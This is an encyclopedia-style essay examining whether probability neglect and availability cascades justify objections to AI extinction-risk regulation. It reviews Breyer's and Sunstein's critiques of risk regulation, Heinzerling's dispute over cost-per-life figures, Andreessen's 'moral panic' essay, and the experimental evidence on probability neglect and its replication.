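# Probability neglect and availability cascades as objections to fear-driven AI regulation

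## The technocratic critique of risk regulation and its use against AI laws

Probability neglect and availability cascades are two explanations of why a society may come to fear the wrong dangers. People who neglect probability focus on how bad an outcome would be and give too little weight to how likely it is. In an availability cascade, a belief seems more plausible as more people voice it in public, which leads still more people to voice it. Around 2000, legal scholars in the United States used both ideas to explain what they regarded as wasteful regulation of chemicals, waste dumps and other hazards. Opponents of new AI laws have since made a similar case against rules meant to keep advanced AI from killing or permanently disempowering humanity. They argue that vivid stories frighten the public and that politicians respond with laws that cost more than they are worth.

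Both objections rest on a technocratic critique of regulation, which holds that lay fear distorts it and that experts who weigh probabilities, costs and benefits should set its priorities. Cass Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, contrasted this view with a populist one. Technocrats think that ordinary people are often ill-informed and that regulators should follow the evidence, though they concede that science leaves gaps. Populists distrust experts and think a democratic government should respond to what its citizens fear. Sunstein, a law professor then at the University of Chicago, sided largely with the technocrats. He counted Stephen Breyer among them, whose short book on health and safety rules gave the critique its best-known form.

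### Breyer's vicious circle

Breyer was a federal appeals judge when he gave the lectures that became *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), and he joined the Supreme Court a year after the book appeared. In *From Technocrat to Democrat*, Sunstein (2014) summarized the book as arguing that the United States government spends too much on small problems and too little on large ones.

Breyer traced the problems of risk regulation to three things that reinforce one another: public perception, the reaction of Congress, and the uncertainty of the science. Todd Zubler's (1994) book note, also titled *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, describes the cycle. Ordinary people misjudge small technical risks, and Breyer doubted they could be taught to do better, because he thought such "inhuman" problems poorly suited to the way people normally think. Congress listens to voters and wants to act strongly, but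 it cannot write detailed scientific standards, so its laws are inconsistent and sometimes irrational. When those laws fail to protect people, the public grows cynical and at times hysterical, and demands stronger action.

Scientific uncertainty makes this worse. Nobody can expose people to a chemical for decades to learn whether it is safe, so regulators extrapolate from short tests and from animals, using assumptions they cannot prove. The result looks like guesswork to outsiders. Public concern rises, and interest groups can plausibly claim that the standards are too weak. Agencies, now more sensitive to bad publicity, tighten their rules further.

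Breyer named three faults in the regulation that comes out of this process. One was tunnel vision, in which an agency pursues its task so far that it loses sight of the cost. His example was *United States v. Ottati & Goss Inc* (1990), for which he had written the appeals court's opinion. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had sued over a 34-acre hazardous waste site near Kingston, New Hampshire. All but one of the defendants settled. The last contested how thoroughly it had to clean up, in a case whose record ran to more than 40,000 pages. The dispute was over an extra $9.3 million, mostly for burning soil that held small amounts of industrial chemicals. According to the retelling in *An Inclusive Litany* (1997), the burning would have raised the number of days a year on which children could eat a little of the dirt without significant harm from 70 to 245. No children ate dirt there,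 because the site was a swamp, and the parties agreed that at least half of the volatile chemicals would evaporate by 2000.

The court's opinion complicates this story slightly. It describes a marsh, two brooks and a pond on or near the site. The judges thought the dispute was probably about who should pay "the added cost of making it extremely clean", but they did not side with the company on every point. They sent the question of the volatile chemicals back to the lower court because the record did not adequately support that court's order on them.

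The next fault on Breyer's list is random agenda selection, meaning that agencies choose which risks to take up largely in response to publicity. Zubler reports that Breyer relied on a 1990 study by the EPA's Science Advisory Board, which compared the public's ranking of risks with that of experts. In *The Laws of Fear*, Sunstein described the same pattern in an EPA project of the same period. The public's chief worries included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents, industrial pollution of waterways and hazardous waste sites, none of which the agency's experts rated "high". The experts did rate indoor radon and indoor air pollution "high", but the public ranked those two at the very bottom. The agency observed, with some concern, that its budget seemed to follow the public's priorities.

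Breyer used "inconsistency" to mean that different agencies put very different prices on a life. Zubler cites two of his figures: a Federal Aviation Administration rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 per life saved, while an EPA rule on hazardous waste disposal implied a cost of $4.2 billion. Agencies also overlooked risks their own rules created. One set of sewage rules would have saved one life every five years, but the incineration it encouraged would have caused two more cancer deaths every year.

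To break the circle, Breyer wanted a small, prestigious group of civil servants with authority across agencies and protection from political pressure. Joseph Biden, who chaired his Supreme Court confirmation hearing in 1994, called this kind of thinking "presumptuous and elitist". In remarks that Sunstein quotes at length, Biden said Americans know that coal dust kills more people than nuclear reactors do but still fear reactors more, and that this is a cultural choice more data would not change. If he was right, some of what Breyer counted as error is a difference in values, which experts have no special standing to correct.

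### Heinzerling's objection to the figures

Contrasts like Breyer's between the aviation rule and the waste rule became familiar largely through a table that John Morrall, an economist at the Office of Management and Budget, published in 1986. It lists 44 federal regulations that cost from $100,000 to $72 billion per life saved, a third of them more than $100 million. In *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998), the law professor Lisa Heinzerling examined the underlying figures and compared the table to an urban legend.

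Many of the most expensive rules, she found, had never taken effect. In many of those cases the agency itself had decided that the benefits did not justify the costs, which is the judgment a technocrat would want it to make. Morrall had also replaced the official risk estimates for some rules with lower ones, which reduced the number of lives saved and raised the cost of each. For every rule he discounted future lives, cutting the number by ten per cent for each year that would pass before the rule saved them. This greatly reduced the benefits of rules that prevent cancer, since many cancers take decades to develop. By Morrall's own estimate, a workplace limit on arsenic would save 11.7 lives a year. Discounting cut that figure to about 0.35, which made the rule look more than thirty times as expensive.

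Heinzerling recalculated the costs from the agencies' own estimates, without discounting, and found that all but two of the rules cost less than $5 million per life saved. Studies of the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs commonly put the value of a "statistical life" at $3 million to $7 million, so most of the supposedly scandalous rules had reasonable costs. She thought even her figures were too high, because they counted only deaths from cancer and left out other illness and environmental damage.

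John Donohue, in *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*, accepted much of this criticism but rejected Heinzerling's refusal to discount. Morrall had judged about 22 of the 44 rules to be bad value. Donohue calculated that Heinzerling's points about abandoned rules and pessimistic estimates reduced that number to eleven, which he found interesting but hardly a strong endorsement of federal regulation. She got from eleven to two only by not discounting at all. He argued that a zero discount rate overstates the value of regulation as much as Morrall's ten per cent rate understates it, because unspent money can be invested. Instead of spending $40 million now to save ten lives in seven years, a government could invest it at ten per cent, have about $80 million after seven years, and save more than ten lives.

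Heinzerling answered in *Discounting life* that this argument works only if the cost of saving a life rises more slowly than the investment grows, which Donohue had assumed without defending. She added that the argument gives no reason ever to stop investing. After another seven years the fund would hold $160 million, and then $320 million, and nobody would have been saved yet. For her, how much a death thirty years away should count today was a moral question that rates of return could not answer.

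Some of Morrall's rules are wasteful in every version of the count, but the share is half, a quarter or fewer than one in twenty, depending on the value assigned to future lives. Technical training cannot settle what that value should be. Heinzerling wrote that her own figures embodied value judgements as Morrall's did, and that his looked like plain fact because he had printed them to the third decimal place. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions*, she also argued that data gathered by the analyst John Graham and Tammy Tengs did not prove that federal regulation commits the "statistical murder" of 60,000 Americans a year, although Graham had encouraged people to read the data that way. Anyone who says that an AI law costs more than it is worth needs a similar calculation to support the claim, and will have to make the same kind of value judgement in it.

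### Terms

Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) imagines someone who faces a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $900, which is an expected loss of 90 cents. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss is less than a cent. Someone who pays $100 to avoid the first risk may just be highly risk-averse, but if they would pay the same amount to avoid the second, they are ignoring a hundredfold difference in probability.

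The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. After an earthquake, more people buy earthquake insurance, then drop it as the memory fades. Sunstein noted that the habit can be sensible, since past events are often the best guide to future ones. It fails when news coverage or drama makes a rare event easy to recall.

Economists distinguish risk, where people can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, from Knightian uncertainty, where they can name the outcomes but cannot say how likely each one is. Sunstein adds an important qualification in a footnote, that people who cannot assign probabilities "might do well to focus on the worst case". A large part of the dispute is over whether AI falls under this qualification or under his main argument. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), Matthew Tokson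 describes the future risks of AI as uncertain and hard to quantify, but argues that policymakers should address them now.

Extinction-level AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans or permanently disempowers them. Most people picture a sudden event, in which a machine much cleverer than its makers turns on them. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a slower route, in which many smaller disruptions weaken democratic institutions, markets and social trust until a modest shock causes failures that spread between systems and end in irreversible collapse. Such a collapse meets the definition only if humanity dies out or never regains control of its future. Gradual erosion is less vivid than a sudden attack, so if vividness drives public demand for protection, people should demand protection against the sudden version and neglect the slow one, as they did radon.

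### The argument in five premises

Applied to AI, the technocratic critique comes to this:

- P1: Public demand for AI regulation follows the vividness of extinction scenarios, not their likelihood.
- P2: Social cascades amplify that demand beyond what the evidence supports.
- P3: Reliable expert judgement puts the probability of extinction-level harm from AI low.
- P4: Regulation that answers the demand costs more than the reduction in risk is worth.
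- P5: Governments should therefore shield decisions about AI from public fear and give them to experts.

P1 is probability neglect. Sunstein claimed that when a bad outcome stirs strong emotion, people ask government to act even if the outcome is improbable, and government may then regulate heavily because its citizens have stopped considering the odds. He thought probability moves people much less than standard theory predicts, not that they ignore it altogether. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein 1999) is the source of P2 and also coined the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who start cascades on purpose. P3 and P4 come from Breyer's comparisons of expert rankings with public ones and of costs with lives saved. P5 comes from both Breyer and Kuran and Sunstein, who all wanted civil servants to be better insulated from mass demands for regulatory change.

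The premises do not all support the conclusion equally. P1 and P2 concern how a belief spreads, and a true belief can spread for bad reasons. A neighbour who panics about a smell of gas because of a film he saw last night may still have a leak. Kuran and Sunstein allowed for this when they wrote that the campaigns of availability entrepreneurs sometimes bring social benefits. So even proving that fear of AI is a cascade would leave open whether AI is dangerous. It would remove one reason for thinking so, which is that many other people do.

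The argument therefore depends mostly on P3, which needs P4's support because even a small chance of killing everyone can mean a large expected loss. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all is an expected loss of 8,000 lives. A critic who is sure that the danger is remote still has to estimate how remote it is, how far a particular law would reduce it, and what the law would cost. At the same probability, a low-cost law may be justified when an unpopular or clumsy one is not.

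P5 is the conclusion of the other four, but its dependence on P3 is easy to miss. The case for having experts decide instead of the public is that experts know the odds. If nobody knows the odds, there is no figure by which to judge public fear excessive, and giving the decision to experts would only replace one group's guess with another's.

The critique does not always favour less regulation. Breyer's argument applied to radon as much as to toxic waste, because experts thought radon was a serious risk and the public was unconcerned. Sunstein made the same point about availability, which leads to weak controls on large risks that are hard to picture as well as strict controls on small risks that are easy to picture. A consistent technocrat who came to doubt P3 would have to ask for stricter AI laws, possibly stricter than voters want.

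### Who has made the argument about AI

One forceful critic of AI fear is Marc Andreessen, co-founder and general partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with money in AI companies. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he complained of a "full-blown moral panic" about AI and wrote that various actors were already using it to demand new restrictions and laws. Rachel Shin (2023) reported in *Fortune* that he told the technology writer Ben Thompson he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

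Much of the five-premise argument appears in the essay in some form. He traces the fear to fiction, insisting that AI is not killer software that will "decide to murder the human race", as in the movies. He also describes the fear as spreading from person to person, defining a moral panic as "a social contagion" that convinces people a new technology will destroy the world or society, a passage SiliconANGLE (2023) highlighted. He allows that a panic may begin with a legitimate concern, but says it then inflates the concern until serious problems become harder to deal with. He treats the whole promise of the technology as what society would lose by restricting it, and calls its development a moral obligation to our children and our future.

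Andreessen's version of P3 differs from Breyer's. Breyer contrasted public rankings of risk with the measured judgement of an agency's scientists. Andreessen dismisses the danger on the ground that AI is by nature a technology that people own and control like any other. He offers no estimate of the danger's probability to a reader who doubts that people will keep control of AI.

Marc Andreessen also questioned the motives of people who advocate AI regulation. Using an economist's terms drawn from Prohibition, he divided them into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who stand to profit from the rules. But he has a financial interest too, because he invests in AI companies and gains if governments leave them alone. A critic writing in *Disconnect*, a technology newsletter, pointed out that his firm had been among the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency and moved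 on to AI when the hype collapsed. His arguments may still be sound, but he cannot claim the disinterest that Breyer wanted in civil servants.

In a post called *Availability Cascades*, Andreessen calls Kuran and Sunstein's article the most important idea and paper he has come across in the last 20 years, and he accurately explains both the cascade and the availability entrepreneur. But the post does not mention AI, and in his separate essay on AI he writes about panic, hysteria and contagion instead. Readers who cite the post as an application of the theory to AI laws are making a connection that Andreessen did not make.

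The post creates other difficulties for the argument. Andreessen says that one cannot judge a topic's importance by whether a cascade has formed around it, which is the limit on P1 and P2 described above. He also lists experts and professors, along with activists and pressure groups, among those whose purpose is to start cascades. Anyone who believes that has little reason to trust the expert judgement in P3 or to hand over decisions as P5 requires. Finally, he finds cascades nearly everywhere. He says that democracy and individualism spread through them, that startup founders make their living from them, and that the post itself is an attempt to start one. Under such a broad definition, enthusiasm for AI is as good a candidate for a cascade as fear of AI.

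Other objections to AI controls share a premise with the critique but don't depend on its psychological claims. In Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, an interviewer raised with the AI safety researcher David Krueger the objection that heavy-handed regulation slows innovation and lets the best-connected firms concentrate power. This objection supports P4, and it would hold equally well if the public were calm and judged the probabilities correctly. The interviewer said afterward that Krueger had considered many such counterarguments.

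Material for P2 can also come from people who are not attacking AI regulation. A writer in *New Humanist* describes AI pessimists who go on podcasts, debate shows and YouTube channels to make "sci-fi risks" feel more tangible and credible. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the magazine that public awareness is "one of the most important factors" in managing catastrophic AI risk. Kuran and Sunstein's term fits such campaigners well, since they openly try to make a danger more salient, but it fits a doctor who campaigns about radon equally well.

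Calling the public's fear "panic" presupposes that it is out of proportion, whereas attributing it to probability neglect or an availability cascade is a causal claim that investigators can test. If probability neglect explains support for AI laws, that support should hardly change when people hear that extinction is ten or a hundred times less likely than they had thought. If an availability cascade explains belief in the danger, that belief should rise as people hear more others voice it, even without new evidence.

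## Probability neglect: definition and experiments

Sunstein introduced probability neglect with examples of people who go to great lengths to avoid a danger they agree is remote. *Probability Neglect* describes travellers who take the train after a plane crash that many people blame on terrorism. Some of them refuse to fly even though they admit that the risk is exceedingly small.

In defining the error, he wrote that it is not fully rational to treat a 1 per cent chance of something as nearly equivalent to a 99 per cent chance of it, or even to a 10 per cent chance. He claimed only that fear weakens people's response to the odds, so one strong reaction to one remote danger is not enough to show neglect. To show it, one must compare how the same people, or similar people, respond to the same outcome at two or more probabilities.

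Sunstein also thought that people attend more to probability when they can see what they would give up for a precaution. He cites an unpublished study in which frequent flyers were less willing than other travellers to spend money or wait longer to reduce the risk of an air disaster. People who say in a survey that they want AI regulated usually do not see what they would give up for it.

Probability neglect can make people too calm as well as too fearful. They tend to sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe" without asking how unsafe. In insurance experiments that Sunstein describes, people would pay little or nothing to cover risks below a certain threshold, but much more than the expected loss for risks above it. In another study, 90 per cent of people who were told that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip said they would not wear a seat belt. The economics blog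 post *Is there a neglect of low-probability gains?* (Marginal Revolution, 2022) reproduces a summary of seven studies in which 2,890 participants similarly tended to turn down small chances of winning, such as a 1 per cent chance of $99, even when they could not lose any money.

One person may sensibly ignore a 1-in-500,000 risk of death, but a government should not, because if 200 million people face that risk, about 400 of them will die. Someone who hears that the chance of extinction from AI is 1 in 1,000 and concludes that AI is safe is making the same mistake as someone who panics at the figure.

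### What probability neglect is not

Probability neglect is most easily confused with the availability heuristic. The heuristic distorts a person's estimate of a probability, whereas someone who neglects probability may have an accurate estimate but make little use of it. Better figures should correct a distorted estimate but may have no effect on neglect.

Sunstein conceded that in practice it is often hard to tell whether people are neglecting probability or overestimating it, and some of his own evidence is ambiguous in this way. In one experiment, people offered more for flight insurance against "terrorism" than for flight insurance against all causes, which would also cover terrorism. He thought the word brought up images of disaster that crowded out thoughts of probability, but it may equally have made an attack seem more likely. He also cites an experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi,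 who gave people conflicting accounts of a risk, one from industry and one from government. They gave more weight to the more alarming account, whichever side it came from. By Sunstein's own distinction, this is weak evidence of neglect, because people who do this are raising their estimate of the risk.

Prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles, describes a milder departure from the odds. In this theory people multiply the value of an outcome by a decision weight instead of by its probability, and they give small probabilities too much weight. Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, used this formula for the weight w of a probability p:

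w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Here γ measures how sensitive a person is to changes in probability, and δ sets the general height of the weights. If both equal 1, the weight equals the probability. If γ falls to 0.5, a 1 per cent chance gets a weight of about 0.09 and a 99 per cent chance about 0.91. This person greatly overweights the small chance but still gives the large one about ten times as much weight. As γ approaches zero, every probability between impossibility and certainty gets the same weight, which is complete neglect, so overweighting and neglect are points on one scale. Sunstein remarked that prospect theory could be read as emphasizing a form of probability neglect, though the theory gives emotion no special role.

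Risk aversion can also explain a high payment, but for small risks the payment should still rise roughly in proportion to the probability.

A considered dislike of dreadful deaths has a similar effect. Some scholars of risk hold that ordinary people have a "rival rationality", in which it matters whether a danger is voluntary, controllable, fairly distributed or especially dreaded. Biden made an argument of this kind when he defended Americans who fear reactors more than coal dust. Sunstein accepted part of it. He thought, for instance, that government should take particular care over risks concentrated among the poor. But he doubted that it explains most disagreements between experts and the public. He wrote that when people worry much more than experts do about shark attacks, nuclear power or terrorism, neglect of probability is a large part of the reason.

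His answer needs evidence about how people respond when the odds change. Dread can justify paying more to prevent one kind of death than another at every level of probability, but it can't justify paying the same to remove a 1-in-a-million chance of a dreadful death as to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance. Strong concern fits either explanation, so only a response that stays the same as the odds change is evidence of neglect.

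### The first experiments

Sunstein found the clearest support for his view in an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, reported in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a bad outcome and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The bad outcome was a $20 penalty for some people and a short, painful but not dangerous electric shock for others. The median payment to avoid the penalty was $1 when its probability was 1 per cent and $18 when it was 99 per cent. For the shock, the corresponding payments were $7 and $10.

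A stronger dislike of shocks cannot explain these figures. People said they would pay more to avoid the shock than to avoid the penalty when the chance was 1 per cent, but less when it was 99 per cent. If they had thought the shock was worse, they should have offered more to avoid it at both probabilities. However, the payments were hypothetical, and each person saw only one of the probabilities, so nobody knowingly treated the two chances alike.

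Rottenstreich and Hsee also drew a more modest conclusion than Sunstein. They proposed that emotion makes prospect theory's weighting function more curved. People become more sensitive to the steps from impossible to possible and from nearly certain to certain, but less sensitive to changes in between. On this account, γ is lower for frightening outcomes but need not be close to zero.

Sunstein's own experiment concerned arsenic in drinking water. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk, and divided them at random into four groups. The risk was either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000. The question either just mentioned cancer or described it as gruesome and intensely painful, eating away at the internal organs. The students chose from seven amounts between $0 and "$800 or more". Their mean payments, with medians in brackets,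 were:

| Risk eliminated | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71.25 ($25) | $132.95 ($100) |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194.44 ($100) | $241.30 ($100) |

A tenfold rise in risk increased the mean payment by 173 per cent under the plain description and by 81 per cent under the gruesome one. Sunstein called this difference highly suggestive but acknowledged that it was not statistically significant. The experiment is weaker than the percentages suggest. The two increases were nearly equal in dollars, at about $123 and $108, and the gruesome description has the smaller percentage mainly because it started from a higher base, $133 rather than $71. The answer form's range included ten times $71, but its top amount was well below ten times $133, so students who read the gruesome description could not have raised their mean payment tenfold.

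The same experiment also produced a firmer result. When the responses to both descriptions were combined, the tenfold rise in risk increased the mean payment by 113 per cent, which was statistically significant but far short of tenfold. The students took the odds into account, but far too little, whether or not the question was worded to frighten them.

Other researchers found an even weaker response to probability when they gave no gruesome description. Howard Kunreuther and his colleagues, whose work Sunstein reports, asked people what they would pay for insurance. The average did not vary among risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. It was also basically the same for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000. Each person saw only one of these figures, and people may reasonably find "1 in 68,000" hard to interpret without a comparison. But this insensitivity to probability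 persists when people see several risks together. In an early study of fatal risks, more than 40 per cent of respondents would pay the same amount despite a large change in probability. In a later study, people offered only 20 per cent more for a reduction three times as large in the risk of serious injury.

These findings count against P1, the premise that vividness drives public demand, as much as for it. If people respond just as weakly to the odds of dull risks, then a weak response to the odds of extinction would not show that vividness had caused it, because unfamiliarity with small numbers would be enough to explain it. People may also take more account of probability when they buy things than when they answer surveys, since Sunstein notes that car prices vary with the probability of serious harm in an accident.

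Peter Sandman and his colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of emotion. They compared nuclear waste, which tends to outrage people, with radon, which does not. People reacted no more strongly to nuclear waste when its risk was 1 in 100,000 than when it was ten times lower. When the two hazards carried the same risk, people saw nuclear waste as more threatening and were more willing to act against it. Outrage had nearly as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. People might have been more concerned about nuclear waste at equal risk because they had considered the matter and judged it the worse hazard, for example because a company or government imposes it on them. It is harder to defend their identical response to a tenfold difference in risk this way.

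Sandman's team also tried to correct the effect by showing people how the risks compared with normal levels, but outrage still mattered about as much as a 2,000-fold difference in risk. They concluded that explanations from a distrusted source may not help much, and neither may bare probabilities from a trusted one. They also concluded that a trusted, neutral source can considerably reduce people's sense of threat by offering comparisons and a standard for action.

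People's feelings about a risk may not depend on its probability, even when their decisions do. In one line of research, people waited through a countdown for a painful shock. Their bodies reacted more strongly when the shock was more intense, but its probability made no difference. In a related study of risky investments, probability affected the prices people would pay but had little effect on how worried they said they were. So if the odds of harm from AI changed, a person's view of a law could change while their worry stayed the same, and asking only about worry would not reveal the change.

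### Replications and newer tests

Rottenstreich and Hsee's paper has a poor replication record, though the failure concerns its first study rather than the experiment with the shocks. In that study, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite movie star. When both prizes were certain, 35 per cent chose the kiss, compared with 70 per cent when each prize had only a 1 per cent chance. People seemed to discount the kiss less than the money, which fitted the theory that odds matter less for emotionally rich outcomes.

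*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated that study with 7,218 people, as one of 28 findings it tested in dozens of countries. In the repeat, 51 per cent chose the kiss when it was certain and 47 per cent when it was unlikely. The original effect size was 0.74, and the new one was −0.08, a small effect in the opposite direction. The original sample was so small that the margin of error around its estimate ran from almost zero to 1.74.

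*Many Labs 2* did not include the shock experiment. An online atlas of replications, FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, lists the *Many Labs 2* attempt as the only replication of the paper. The failed replication weakens the general theory, which was supposed to cover pleasant outcomes as well as painful ones. The shock figures remain unconfirmed, which is a good reason not to rely on them heavily.

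Later research with a different method supports the idea better. In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (2014), Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz first asked students at the University of Basel how much they would pay to avoid each of twelve drug side effects, such as insomnia, fever or memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of drugs, each with some chance of a side effect. They also chose between pairs of lotteries in which the amounts they had named replaced the side effects. A student who followed the same rule in both tasks should have made matching choices.

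Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. Drug A has a 15 per cent chance of causing fever, and drug B a 10 per cent chance of causing insomnia. The expected loss is 3 francs for A and 2.50 for B, so a student who weighs outcomes by their probabilities takes B, while one who compares only the worst outcomes takes A, because fever is less bad than insomnia. Choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad is usually called maximin, though Pachur and colleagues call it minimax. This rule ignores probability entirely, so following it is the pure form of probability neglect.

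In the first study, of 40 students, maximin best fitted the choices of 5 per cent when money was at stake and 45 per cent when side effects were. The share whose choices fitted expected value fell from 60 to 30 per cent. A study of 96 students found a larger shift towards maximin, from 21 to 76 per cent. Another study, of 80 students, used pleasant outcomes such as a sea view or a free massage, and found that 39 per cent looked only at the best outcome, compared with 4 per cent when the prizes were money. That result is in some tension with the failed replication of the kiss study, which also concerned pleasant outcomes.

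The study of 96 students also recorded which figures they looked at, by hiding the figures behind on-screen boxes that students had to click. In the money problems, students looked up outcomes and probabilities about equally often, roughly 5.5 times each per problem. In the drug problems, they looked up outcomes 4.5 times and probabilities 4 times on average. The difference is real but small. Students were still interested in the probabilities in the drug problems, but they may have given them little weight after looking at them.

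Pachur and colleagues could not rule out that explanation. When they pooled the students' choices, prospect theory with a strongly curved weighting function fitted the drug problems about as well as maximin did. Suter and colleagues therefore gave 82 participants many more problems, 44 of each kind, to model each person separately. In the money problems, prospect theory best described 95 per cent of the comparison group, and maximin described none of them. In the drug problems, maximin described 31 per cent of participants, prospect theory described 29 per cent, and neither rule described the other 40 per cent. The team concluded that emotionally rich outcomes lead some people, but not all, to neglect probability.

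One objection to this research is that people can multiply a sum of money by its probability but can't do the same with a side effect such as a fever. To test this, Suter's team showed half the participants the monetary value they had given each side effect, which hardly changed their choices. The team also found that people were less sensitive to probability for large monetary losses than for small ones, so whether outcomes are stated in money cannot be the whole explanation.

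A more recent paper, *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?* by Philips, Pachur and colleagues, tested one explanation for this pattern. If emotion uses up mental capacity and forces people into a simpler rule, time pressure should make them neglect probability more. Philips and colleagues told about half of 153 students in Belgium to choose as fast as they could. In the drug problems, the choices of about 61 per cent fitted a rule that ignores probability, both with and without time pressure. Philips and colleagues suggest that people may instead be trying to avoid regret, though they call this speculative. Their result implies that giving people plenty of time to decide will not by itself make them use the odds.

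The evidence for probability neglect is stronger than the replication of the kiss study suggests, but weaker than Sunstein's account implies. The best of it comes from students' hypothetical choices between medicines with side effects, and many of those students did consider the probabilities. No participant in these experiments had to weigh a small chance of human extinction against the cost of a law.

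### Three supporters of an AI law

Suppose three people all want a strict law on advanced AI because they fear extinction. They would give the same answer in an opinion poll about the law.

The first supporter thinks AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction. That figure may be far too high, and she may have got it from a film. But if she would drop her support on learning that the chance was negligible, she is using probability properly and at worst has the wrong number, which is the kind of error the availability heuristic produces.

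The second thinks the chance is 0.1 per cent and considers even that intolerable. That is an expected loss of eight million lives, so she can be alarmed without committing any fallacy. She may also think extinction worse than the sum of the deaths, as people with a "rival rationality" might. To find out whether she is neglecting probability, one would have to ask her how low the chance must fall before she stopped wanting the law, since any definite answer would show that the odds matter to her.

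The third supporter would want the same law at any probability of extinction. Even at one in a trillion, where the expected loss is less than a hundredth of one life, she would accept whatever the law cost. Of the three, only she clearly shows probability neglect, assuming the law is costly and extinction is her only reason for wanting it. Someone who also expects the law to prevent fraud could sensibly support it whatever the chance of extinction. Sunstein's exception for people who cannot assign probabilities would apply to another supporter who wants the law because she thinks nobody knows the odds.

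The comparison also shows why P1 is hard to test. Support for a law is usually a yes or a no, and a sensible person's answer changes only at the break-even probability, above which the law is worth its cost. Suppose a law would remove the danger entirely, at a cost society considers equivalent to losing 80,000 lives. Its break-even probability is then 1 in 100,000. If the law removed only a tenth of the danger, its break-even probability would be 1 in 10,000. In both cases, a careful person would support the law whether the chance of the danger was 20 per cent or 0.1 per cent. An experiment that found equal support at those two probabilities would therefore not show faulty reasoning.

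A good experiment would therefore ask people how much they would give up for the law, such as by accepting higher prices or delayed medical advances, with no upper limit on the answer. The experimenter would tell randomly chosen groups that a neutral panel puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Other groups would hear the same odds for a less frightening outcome, such as a large financial loss. Afterwards, everyone would give their own estimate of the chance, since people who distrust the panel may rely on their own estimate and only appear to ignore the odds.

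If neglect explains support for the law, the amount people would sacrifice should fall steeply as the odds of the financial loss fall, but hardly at all as the odds of extinction fall. If people instead fear extinction more after careful thought, they should offer more to prevent it than to prevent the financial loss at every probability, but the two amounts should fall about equally steeply. To test for the availability heuristic, the experimenter could also tell some participants a vivid story. They should then report a higher chance of extinction and be willing to pay more in line with that estimate.

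If the average sacrifice fell by much less than the odds did, the average alone would not show whether everyone was responding weakly or some people were ignoring the odds while others followed them closely. Suter's team found the second pattern when they modelled people individually. To learn which supporters of an AI law fit P1's description, the experimenter would need to show each participant several probabilities.

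## Availability cascades: mechanism and founding cases

The experiments on probability neglect tested people individually and did not let them confer. Kuran and Sunstein thought that research of this kind left out a large part of any public scare. A mental shortcut may explain why one person overrates a danger, but they wanted to know why millions of Americans came to share the same mistaken fear at the same time. They argued that people form beliefs about risk largely by watching one another. P2, the premise that social cascades amplify demand for AI laws beyond what the evidence supports, rests on this theory.

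### How a cascade builds

A cascade usually begins with a striking event, such as a chemical spill. Few people have the time or training to judge the danger, so they go by what others seem to think. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a man called Ames who appears to believe that a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has serious doubts but defers to Ames. Cotton would have dismissed the idea as silly, but he takes it seriously when he finds that two people believe it. Douglas and Entin then accept it without further thought. This is an informational cascade, in which people adopt a belief because others appear to hold it and may know more. It can happen only if some people are easier to persuade than others, because otherwise they would all change their minds at once.

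In a reputational cascade, people voice a belief to win approval or avoid censure, whatever they privately think. During a scare, someone who calls for emergency measures rarely has to justify them, while someone who urges patience must explain at length and may look callous. An official who thinks a spill is harmless may still express concern in case the public later decides it was serious. Kuran calls misstating what one believes "knowledge falsification" and misstating what one wants done "preference falsification".

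People who repeat a claim they doubt can lead others to believe it. Suppose two neighbours say that a canal is poisoned, and a third, who doubts it, agrees so as not to seem heartless. A fourth hears three warnings and becomes alarmed, though she would have felt safe if she had known about the third neighbour's doubts.

Each warning also makes the danger easier to call to mind, and people who rely on the availability heuristic then judge it more likely. Even one person repeating a warning can have this effect. Meanwhile the doubters fall silent, which Kuran and Sunstein call an "unavailability cascade". A resident who thinks her neighbours are overreacting can at first find other sceptics to talk to and sceptical editorials to read. As the weeks pass she finds fewer of both and begins to wonder whether she has missed something obvious.

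Availability entrepreneurs, who start cascades on purpose, publicize carefully chosen incidents, pass selected information to reporters and compare a new problem with a notorious old one. Many of them believe what they say, since they hear the same stories as everyone else. Corporations that want limits on damages use the same method when they draw attention to a few enormous jury awards. When a campaign reaches Congress, members hold hearings that give the campaigners a platform, and voters respond with letters and calls. Legislators then see what looks like broad support for a law, although some of it is insincere and much of the rest depends on hearsay.

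A cascade stops when nobody gains by changing what they say. The belief and the law based on it may then survive even if scientists discredit the original evidence, because a lone dissenter becomes unpopular and persuades few people. The same facts can lead to very different results, depending on which cascade starts. Kuran and Sunstein think this helps explain why the French largely accept nuclear power while many Americans fear it.

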